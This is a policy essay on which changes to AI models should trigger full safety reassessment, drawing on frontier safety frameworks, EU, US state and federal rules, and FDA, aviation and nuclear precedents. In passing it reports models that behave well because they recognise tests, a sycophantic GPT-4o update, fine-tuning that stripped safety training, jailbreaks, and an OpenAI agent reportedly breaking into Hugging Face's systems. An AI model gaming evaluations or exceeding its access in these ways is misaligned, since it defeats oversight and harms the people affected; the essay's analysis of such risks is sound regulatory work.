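Frameworks often measure danger against a fixed baseline. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with a model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Developers using a fixed baseline therefore assess each new model on the whole increase in danger since that date.

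Some frameworks also let a company consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds beyond what competitors' models already make possible. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may use it only if overall risk does not increase. Google DeepMind added marginal risk to its deployment decisions that September.

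Anthropic now has a fuller procedure. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument, it must describe in its Risk Report competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and its own efforts to bring about regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the policy.

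The case for counting only added risk is that a developer controls only its own models. If people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, withholding another model prevents little harm and denies everyone its benefits. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky replies that the policy had always warned that such promises might not last if other developers didn't make similar ones.

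Small increases in risk can accumulate across an industry as well as across one company's versions. Suppose that 5 percent of untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the resources of 2023, and that each developer accepts a model that raises this rate by up to two percentage points over the best competing model. Three companies releasing models in turn could bring the rate to 17 percent after six releases, even though each release added only two points. If every release had to stay within two points of the 2023 figure instead, the second increase would exceed the limit.

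Risk can also grow when every company's model is equally capable. Suppose five companies offer such a model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance in any month that someone finds a general way around its safeguards. The first company adds 10 percentage points to the chance that at least one model is open to misuse. Each later company adds less, and the fifth adds only 6.6 points, but the total chance with all five is 41 percent.

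The argument that a release adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose is strongest when a competitor has released weights that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. It is weaker when the competitor runs the model on its own servers and could still fix or withdraw it. If two companies each justify a release by pointing to the other's, they may create a risk that both could have avoided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

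### What outsiders can check

Outside experts test some major releases. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists nine organisations that tested GPT-5, and the longest continuous access any of them had was two to three weeks. OpenAI had the final say on what its system card reported about their work, and had to approve anything they published from pre-release tests. Two organisations examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4. These evaluators looked for dangers in a new model, which differs from deciding whether a later version is similar enough to skip the same tests.

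Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above its automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if the Trust asks for one. A third party also checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Most other developers promise less. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

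Developers rarely publish the margin they used, the results that came close to it, or the changes they decided were too small to assess. When a developer puts out a minor release without publishing a comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether the release passed easily, passed narrowly or was never compared.

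## Which changes should trigger a full reassessment?

A company that promises to retest a model after a large enough change can later change that promise. Legal triggers are harder to revise, and lawmakers have written several for medical devices and AI. Most let the developer judge whether a change is large enough, but they differ on which earlier version the developer must compare the new one against.

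### The rule for changed devices

Under the regulation explained in FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, a manufacturer that alters its own cleared device must file a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use. FDA gives a significant change of material, energy source or manufacturing process as an example. Because of the word "could", the manufacturer has to file before anyone knows whether the device has become worse.

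FDA has tried to clarify which device changes require a new submission almost since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976. Manufacturers strongly opposed its 2011 draft guidance, predicting an exponential rise in submissions. In 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by statute, as the law firm Sidley (2017) recounts. The current guidance replaced a 1997 version, and FDA did not intend it to change policy significantly. A broad trigger for AI models would probably meet the same objection, since developers update models far more often than most manufacturers redesign devices.

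FDA tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version, however many smaller changes they have made since then without filing. Suppose four successive design changes each cut an infusion pump's battery life by 3 percent. The manufacturer has to ask whether the total loss of about 11 percent, rather than the latest 3 percent, could significantly affect safety. RegDesk, a company that sells regulatory software, lists the cumulative effect of changes among the topics of the current guidance.

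This comparison has a fixed reference only until the next clearance. Once FDA clears the pump with its shorter battery life, the manufacturer compares later changes with that version, which FDA may also have cleared by comparison with an earlier device. The rule limits the changes that can build up between clearances but does not prevent predicate creep across them. It also relies on the manufacturer to decide whether a change is significant, and a manufacturer that doesn't file keeps its reasoning in its own records.

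FDA's criteria for software are more specific. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, lists three kinds of change that may need a new submission: changes that create or alter a risk of significant harm, changes to the controls against such harm, and changes that significantly affect clinical function or performance. Other changes usually need no submission. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, FDA's draft software guidance exempted fixes that only strengthen cybersecurity and changes that only return a device to its last cleared specification.

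The question about risk controls would work well for AI models because it would cover a rewritten safety filter or a new round of refusal training even if every capability score stayed the same. But FDA expected many updates to machine-learning software to involve retraining or a new architecture and therefore to need review, so it considered authorizing some changes in advance.

### Triggers in EU law

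The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants. The provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule does not cover general-purpose models as such, so a new version of a frontier model does not trigger it.

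Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the Act's own threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training took many orders of magnitude less compute than any of these thresholds.

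Under the guidelines, by contrast, the original provider can spend more than a third of the original compute on updates without legally creating a new model, because versions from the same pretraining run count as one model. Its duties continue throughout, and the Code of Practice specifies when it must reassess the model.

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code, developers run light, often automated tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. They can define these points by time, training or inference compute, user access or affordances, among other things. They then widen the assessment or repeat it in full, depending on what the tests, monitoring and incident reports show.

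Measure 7.6 requires a developer to carry out a full reassessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Further post-training, extra tools or more inference compute can undermine that justification if they materially change what the model can do, tends to do or is able to reach. So can a new pattern of use, a serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model, or a better test that casts doubt on earlier results. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change.

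Developers must also reassess their most capable models for the report due every six months. The Code exempts similarly safe models, unchanged models, and models that the developer will follow with a more capable one within a month.

These triggers cover the new tools that Appendix 2 leaves off its list of differences. They should also catch small changes that add up, because the developer has to check whether its last reported justification still holds, however small the latest update was. But the Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "materially", and the developer is the first to decide whether the word applies.

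### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. The law leaves it to the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to define a substantial modification. Each must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

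The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a published criterion has some legal force. But the developer can set a high threshold or change it later. The trigger also leads only to a report, in which large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe which tests they repeat.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires a model to be reassessed after an incident.

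### The federal review of 2026

The federal government's planned trigger for review is a model's capability. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability in cyberattack and defence, so the public cannot know where the threshold lies. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described the order as a major change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

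Officials finalized the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry knew just as little.

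Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on the discussions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework leaves out open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that companies were not allowed to photograph the final text and were relying on memory. One source summarized the definition by saying that developers would know when they were making a new frontier model.

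Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework covers updates. The order does not mention new versions of models that officials have already reviewed, and press accounts do not settle the point. One case suggests that a small change in version number does not exempt a model. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had agreed to a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, cites this as evidence that the review is voluntary in name only. But GPT-5.6 may have qualified for review because of its capabilities, in which case its treatment is little evidence of how officials would handle minor updates.

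Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the form they would release. This reduces the risk that late fine-tuning will weaken safeguards after an early version has passed review, but it doesn't help with changes made after release. If every monthly update needed the full 30 days, a developer would always have a version under review.

A separate set of voluntary commitments could eventually supply a trigger. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. None of the dated commitments covers re-examining updated models, but the standards could include it.

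### What each kind of trigger misses

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows how much it has used before it runs any tests. But a compute trigger misses changes that use little compute and can still sharply alter behaviour, such as compressing the weights or rewriting the system prompt. It also catches harmless work, such as a long training run that improves a model's Estonian. If each update counts separately, a developer can avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into smaller ones. With a limit of one-third of the original compute, eight updates at 30 percent each would use 2.4 times the original compute without reaching the limit. If the rule adds updates together, the second one crosses the limit. A developer could still shift compute elsewhere, for instance by training a large private model and distilling it into the public one, unless the rule also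 counts the private model's compute.

A trigger based on measured capability tracks the danger more closely. It would catch an update that took little compute but made a model much better at finding software flaws. It misses weakened safeguards and any ability that evaluators fail to draw out. Leaked test questions can cause false alarms, and so can chance, especially if a developer runs many tests. A developer can avoid this trigger too by splitting an update, since two rises of 3 points each stay under a per-update limit of 5 points.

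Behavioural triggers call for a full reassessment when a model's refusals, honesty or sycophancy change. They suit compression and fine-tuning, which can change what a model refuses while barely affecting its abilities. But they only catch changes in behaviour that the developer measures, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. They also miss rare misconduct and models that behave well because they recognise the test. A harmless change of tone can trigger an unnecessary reassessment if the grader mistakes it for a change of substance. A developer could evade these triggers by loosening refusals a little each month, or by offsetting looser refusals on one subject with stricter ones on another.

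A deployment trigger would require a full reassessment when a developer adds a tool, opens a model to the public or lets it work unattended, even if the weights are identical. Reviewers can often apply it from the release documents alone, but it misses changes to the weights and tools that customers connect themselves. A strict version would require a full reassessment even for adding a calculator. A developer could get around a looser version by giving the model a browser that only reads pages, then letting it fill in forms, then giving it saved passwords. Each change would look small, but after the last one the model could spend a user's money.

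The main advantage of a time limit is that nobody can dispute when a full reassessment is due, but it can delay the full assessment of harmful updates. If these updates arrive at random within a six-month cycle, the average wait is three months. By then, a developer that releases monthly will have replaced the faulty version, possibly with one that shares the fault. A time limit also requires reassessing models that haven't changed, which can still be useful because attackers find new methods and users build better software around old models. Developers can't postpone reassessment by splitting an update into smaller ones, but they might be able to by renaming it if the time limit is tied to the product name rather than the last full assessment.

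Triggering a reassessment after an incident uses evidence from actual use, which no test can provide, but it comes too late for the first victims. The trigger misses harm that nobody notices or connects to the model, and it can fire when the model wasn't the cause, such as when a customer's password was stolen. A developer could avoid triggering it by treating a pattern of harm as many small events, or by dividing the reports among several versions so that no version has enough to count as serious.

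The trigger also depends on someone reporting the incident. Axios reported in September that the federal framework has no process for companies to publicly disclose incidents caused by unreleased models, even though an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A rule that counted only incidents involving products on the market would miss such a case.

### Five updates, six triggers

Suppose a developer completes a full assessment of a model on 1 January and then releases five updates. The figures are invented, and each change is relative to the previous version.

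| Update | What changed | Training compute added | Score on a hacking test | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February | Weights compressed to 4 bits | None | Same | Down 3 points |
| 2, March | Reinforcement learning on code | 20% of the original | Up 3 points | Same |
| 3, April | Web browser added | None | Same, tested without the browser | Same |
| 4, June | More reinforcement learning on code | 20% of the original | Up 3 points | Same |
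| 5, mid-July | Spelling corrected in the system prompt | None | Same | Same |

In May, an attacker uses the model and its new browser to break into a company's network. The next table shows each trigger as if it were the only one in force.

| Trigger | If each update counts separately | If changes count from the January assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises by more than a third | Never | Update 4, at 40% |
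| Hacking score rises by more than 5 points | Never | Update 4, at 6 points |
| Refusal rate falls by more than 2 points | Update 1 | Update 1 |
| New tool, user group or level of autonomy | Update 3 | Update 3 |
| Six months pass | Never, as each release restarts the clock | Update 5 |
| Serious incident | May, after update 3 | May, after update 3 |

No trigger fires at update 2, although it accounts for half of the rise in hacking ability. Compute and capability triggers detect that rise only if they add the two rounds of training together, and they miss the compression and the browser. The time limit fires at the only update that had no effect. But a regulator could not have dismissed that update without examining it, since a few lines of instructions were enough to cause Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

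Existing rules would also differ in how they treat the series. Measure 7.6 could cover the first four updates if the developer considered the changes material, and the May incident would give the developer another reason to reassess. The Commission's one-third guideline would cover none of the updates because they come from the original provider. In California, the answer would depend on the criteria in the developer's framework.

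### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem. When a manufacturer changes a certified aircraft, US rules require the new version by default to meet today's safety standards, not those that applied to the original. The manufacturer can keep to older standards if the change is not "significant", in areas that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. A change automatically counts as significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

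This cumulative rule did not prevent the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. Larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and after false readings it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

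An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. This made it hard for officials to see how the software affected the whole aircraft. Splitting a change can hide its importance even when nobody intends it to, so a rule that adds changes together needs a reviewer who sees all of them.

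The US rule for nuclear plants, known as 50.59 after its section number, lets an operator alter a plant without prior approval unless the change meets one of several conditions, such as causing a more than minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or making possible a type of accident that the safety report doesn't cover. Replacing the method of analysis used in that report can also require approval. An AI rule could copy this last condition to stop developers from making a new version look safer by switching to an easier test.

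The nuclear rule lets the reference move, because operators update the safety report as they change the plant. Industry guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed compensates by shrinking the allowance. It treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal only if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. After *n* such increases, the remaining gap is at least

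0.9ⁿ × the original gap

so the dose can approach the limit but never reach it by this route.

Under the same method, consider­ation of a model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of dangerous prompts, with a ceiling of 5 percent, would allow the first update to raise the rate by 0.4 points and the twelfth by only about 0.13, leaving the rate just below 3.9 percent. With a constant allowance of 0.4 points, twelve updates could bring it to 5.8 percent. However, smaller steps are harder to test. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5 percent and 90 percent power, a comparison would need about 13,000 independent trials per version for the first update and about 480,000 for the twelfth. At some point a full reassessment would take less work. The method also needs an agreed ceiling, which regulators have for radiation but not for most risks from AI.

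### Combining triggers and adding up changes

The six triggers miss different things, so a dangerous update would be much less likely to escape full reassessment under a rule that used all of them than under a rule that used only one. In the five-update series, only the behavioural trigger catches the weakened refusals on release, and only the deployment trigger catches the browser before the attack.

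False alarms also add up across triggers. If each of six triggers had an independent 10 percent chance of firing on a harmless update, at least one would fire on 47 percent of harmless updates. Developers would object to so many full reassessments, with some justification, and Congress sided with device makers when they objected to FDA's 2011 draft. The Code's two levels offer a way to limit this burden. Some triggers could lead first to a narrower test of whatever changed. For example, if a model refuses fewer requests after compression, its safeguards need new tests, but it seldom needs another search for dangerous biological knowledge.

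I would go straight to a full reassessment after a new pretraining run, a large increase in the model's tools or autonomy, a cumulative rise in dangerous capability beyond the limit, or a serious incident that evaluators did not foresee in the last assessment. A short automated test is least reliable in these cases, because the old questions may no longer be the right ones.

Changes should be counted from the last full assessment, not from the last version that passed a comparison. Anthropic's former fourfold rule worked this way, whereas FDA restarts the count at every clearance. Restarting the count after a full assessment is safe because evaluators have then judged the accumulated change against a safety standard, not just against an earlier version.

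In the five-update series, this combined rule would require new safeguard tests in February and a full reassessment in April, when the developer adds the browser. The April assessment would include the training from March. By June the model would have gained only 20 percent in compute and 3 points in hacking ability since that assessment, and July would be well within the six-month limit. If the May attack happened and the April evaluators had not foreseen it, the developer would need a second full reassessment, making two in total, compared with five if every update required one.

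To apply the rule, an outside reviewer would need a running list of every change since the last full assessment, including changes the developer considered too small to test. Without it, the reviewer could not tell that update 4 was the second round of the same training.

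## Could planned updates be approved in advance?

FDA lets device makers seek authorization for planned changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. A frontier developer could likewise agree on a plan with its regulator at the time of a full assessment, then release several small updates under it.

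### How a PCCP works

FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed a plan with two parts. The first described the changes the maker intended, which formed a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The second described how the maker would make and test those changes. FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but Congress did not authorize them until December 2022, in section 515C of the device law. FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

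Under that guidance, a plan has three parts. The first is a description of modifications, which should be few and specific. For example, the maker of software that marks lung nodules might propose to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner, raising the share of nodules it finds from 90 to at least 92 percent. The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.

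The third part is an impact assessment. The maker compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of all of them. This addresses both the slow accumulation of small changes and the kind of untested combination that caused problems in the ASR XL hip.

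FDA has become stricter about what a plan can cover. The 2019 paper would have let some software go from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definitive diagnosis, or extend to a new group of patients. But a plan for software that monitors healing scars could not have covered a change to diagnosing melanoma. The current guidance requires every planned change to stay within the device's original intended use.

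A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule for changed devices, and rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission. The maker may not release an update that fails the protocol's tests. If it does so anyway, or releases an update without running the tests, and the change would otherwise have needed clearance, the device is "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the maker is breaking that law.

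### Why updated versions can't serve as predicates

Updates made under a plan could speed up predicate creep if each one became a new starting point for comparison. Congress prevented this by requiring that a new device be compared with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains.

Suppose FDA clears a nodule detector that raises false alarms on 5 percent of healthy scans, along with an update plan that allows up to 7 percent in return for finding more nodules. After several updates, the rate reaches 7 percent. A rival then proposes a detector with a rate of 9 percent. Under the rule, FDA must compare the rival's detector with the version it originally cleared, not the updated one on sale, so the gap is four points instead of two. Changes that no reviewer examined individually therefore can't lower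 the standard for the next device.

The protection lasts until the next clearance. If the maker submits the version with 7 percent false alarms and FDA clears it, that version can become a predicate, and the chain continues from there. The rule also means that improvements made under a plan don't raise the standard rivals must meet. If the updates had cut false alarms to 3 percent, a rival at 5 percent would still match the cleared version. A stricter rule for AI models would require any version released under a plan to pass a full assessment before it could become a reference model.

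### Planned changes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Under Article 43, a change to such a system does not require a new conformity assessment if the provider specified the change at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants could plan to retrain it every night on recruiters' decisions, with a limit on how much the selection rates for men and women may differ.

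The main difference from a PCCP is that no outsider approves the planned changes for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provision also has little direct bearing on frontier models, whose developers mostly release separate versions instead of letting the weights change as people use the model.

### FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

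On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change in these devices: the maker's own updates, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the outside company that supplies the model. FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the maker's quality records to authorization before release. One option for changes the maker can anticipate is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

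Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA asks which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system (question 22) and how FDA should deal with changes by a supplier (question 24). The maker would run a modified device through the same benchmarks as before its launch. The passing thresholds would also stay the same, so a series of updates could not gradually lower them.

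FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring suits errors that are frequent and reversible, but it would be much less useful if a frontier model helped one person make a weapon, since the harm might come before anyone noticed a pattern.

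FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to letting the FDA paper's risk grid determine which predicates or review routes are available. The grid rates a device by its independence and by the consequences of a wrong output. The Chamber warned that sharp boundaries between categories would lead makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. Numerical limits in a change plan could have the same effect.

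The agency has little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service knew of none that the agency had authorized, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which was cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk with patients and a fixed protocol to make decisions, so the two sources may disagree about what counts as a generative AI device.

### When a supplier replaces the model

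Suppose a cleared app asks patients about their symptoms and advises them whether to go to hospital. The app's maker wrote the prompts and safety checks but rents the language model from an AI developer. The developer then switches its service to a newer version, which does better on medical exams but tends to reassure people. On the app maker's set of 1,000 emergencies, the app now fails to send 60 patients to hospital, up from 30 with the old model.

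FDA would hold the app's maker responsible, because the agency evaluates the finished device, not the model inside it. But Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI-enabled medical device oversight* (2026) points out that the supplier's model can affect refusals, content policies and other safety-critical behaviour, while the device maker may have limited access to information about the model. Lenz also identifies a gap in the rules, because FDA's quality regulation requires new verification after a design change, and the app's maker hasn't changed its design.

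The maker could detect the switch by rerunning its tests every night, an approach Innolitics put to FDA in 2024. Rerunning all 1,000 emergencies would very probably reveal a doubling of missed cases, but rerunning only 100 would often fail to, because a rise from 3 misses to 6 could easily be chance. A contract that lets the maker stay on the old version until the new one has passed would protect patients better than detecting the switch afterward. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the maker also needs a fallback, such as switching the advice off.

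FDA's proposed remedy for the lack of information is a voluntary master file. The model's developer would send FDA confidential details, and device makers could refer to them in their submissions without seeing them. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer that discloses its ingredients to the drug regulator but not to the drug company that uses the capsules. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care and a commitment to give notice of updates. The file would not authorize the model for any use. FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose all this.

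A master file alone would not bring the replacement within the app's PCCP, because "whatever model the supplier releases next" is too open-ended to count as a specific modification. A narrower plan might accept updates from the same model family if the supplier gave 60 days' notice and described the changes, and if the updated app did not miss more emergencies than the FDA-cleared version by more than a set margin.

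### A sample plan for a frontier model

A frontier developer controls its own weights, so it could make firmer commitments than the app's maker. The following plan is invented. It assumes that evaluators have just fully assessed a chat and coding assistant, including a copy without safeguards, and that this version is the reference model. The developer may make these changes:

| Permitted change | Conditions |
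|---|---|
| Compress the weights | Only to number formats named in the plan |
| Train further on tone, layout or new languages | Regulator can inspect the data; nothing on biology, chemistry or computer security; at most 2% of the original compute in total |
| Edit the system prompt | No new tools, users or permissions |
| Retrain the filter that blocks dangerous requests | Must cover at least the same kinds of harm |
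| Adjust reasoning effort | Never above the highest setting in the full assessment |

Before each release, the developer compares the new version with the reference model on four measures. It runs the biology and hacking tests on copies without safeguards.

| Measure | Reference model | Largest permitted rise | Test items per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 2% | 1 point | 7,800 |
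| Correct answers on hazardous biology | 40% | 3 points | 2,200 |
| Correct answers on hacking | 30% | 3 points | 2,200 |
| Agreement with users' false beliefs | 5% | 2 points | 4,700 |

A version passes only if, on every measure, the data rule out a rise as large as the limit. The plan allows six releases and eight attempts at the tests, including failed ones. Each attempt has a 0.625 percent chance of passing a version that is exactly at a limit, so the chance of wrongly passing any such version over the whole plan is at most 8 × 0.625, or 5 percent. Without the cap on attempts, a developer could retest a bad version until it passed by chance.

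The tests must also rarely fail a good update. With these sample sizes, a version identical to the reference model has a 97.5 percent chance of passing each measure, or about 90 percent for all four if the results are independent. The biology and hacking figures assume the two versions' results differ on a tenth of the questions. At one cent per short reply, the new version's 16,900 answers would cost $169, not including grading.

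Because the reference model stays fixed, six updates together can raise the rate of harmful answers by at most one point, barring test errors. Comparing each update with its predecessor would allow a rise of six points.

The plan also needs a stop condition. The developer must suspend releases, notify the regulator and restore the last sound version within 24 hours if any of these occurs:

- Users or monitors report a serious incident that the full assessment did not foresee.
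- Someone finds a general jailbreak that works on the new version but not on the reference model.
- The new version mentions being tested in at least 10 percentage points more of its test transcripts than the reference model does, which would make their scores hard to compare.

The plan also ends if two versions fail, and it expires after six months in any case. If a fault affects the reference model too, restoring an earlier version won't help, so the developer has to restrict access until it has fixed the problem.

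### Which updates the plan could cover

Of the five updates in the earlier example, only the spelling correction would be cleared under the plan. The plan permits compression, but that update lowered the refusal rate by three points, so it would probably fail the first test. The plan doesn't permit the browser or either round of reinforcement learning on code. It would be more useful to a developer that often adjusts style, languages or running costs between major releases.

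The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows a weakness in any such list. The plan does not permit a new training reward, so that update would have needed separate review. If the plan had permitted it, the fourth test might have caught the problem. But the plan includes that test because GPT-4o has already failed this way, and a plan written in early 2025 could easily have omitted it, as OpenAI's own release tests did.

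New capabilities are even harder to plan for. The maker of the nodule detector can name a measure and a target because its product already looks for nodules. A developer starting a large training run may not know which abilities will emerge, so it can't describe the change or choose the right test.

Even for a known ability, a numerical allowance wouldn't establish that an update is safe. Suppose the plan let the hacking score rise from 30 to 40 percent. The impact assessment would have to establish what attackers could do with a model at 40 percent and whether the safeguards would hold against them. Evaluators can't run an uplift study on a model that doesn't exist yet or test its safeguards by attacking them, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they carry out a long attack. The developer and regulator could still agree beforehand on the tests, the outside evaluators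 and the safeguards required at each level of ability. That would shorten the next full assessment, but the developer would still have to do it.

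## What happens to models already on the market when rules begin?

A change plan starts from a version that has passed a full assessment, but when a new law takes effect, no product has passed the assessment that the law requires. Lawmakers often exempt products already on sale, either temporarily or permanently, which is called grandfathering. The exemption can keep an old product on the market without new proof of safety, and it can also make that product the standard by which the regulator judges new ones. The second effect reaches further because it extends to products that nobody had designed when the law passed.

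### Old devices under the 1976 law

More than 1,700 types of medical device were on sale when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, according to *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010). Manufacturers could keep selling the low- and moderate-risk types without a 510(k). The high-risk types, about 8 percent of the total, needed premarket approval, but only after FDA issued a rule requiring it. A high-risk device already on sale could stay on the market until 90 days after that rule or 30 months after FDA classified the device, whichever came later (Federal Register, 2012). If FDA never issued the rule, the device could stay indefinitely.

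In the meantime, a manufacturer could bring out a new device of the same type by citing the old one as its predicate, so neither had to go through premarket approval. According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, more than 170 high-risk types were in this position, and the arrangement was intended to be temporary. In 1990 Congress told FDA to decide by 1 December 1996 whether to move each remaining type to a lower class or require premarket approval. Hines and colleagues followed the 135 types that were on FDA's list in 1994.

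| Point in time | Types FDA had dealt with |
|---|---|
| 1990 law | 7 (5%) |
| Deadline of 1 December 1996 | 38% |
| When Hines and colleagues wrote, in 2010 | 113 (84%) |

FDA cleared many new devices under the exception while it lasted. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, it cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices through 510(k), compared with 170 original premarket approvals, according to *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. FDA officials told the auditors they were committed to finishing the work but gave no date.

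In 2009, FDA began a final effort to settle the 26 types that were left. According to its *515 Project Status*, FDA called for premarket approval of implantable pacemaker generators in 2012, automated defibrillators in 2015 and metal-on-metal hips in 2016. The decision on hips came three years after the study that traced the ancestry of the ASR XL. FDA settled the last type in 2019, 43 years after the law passed.

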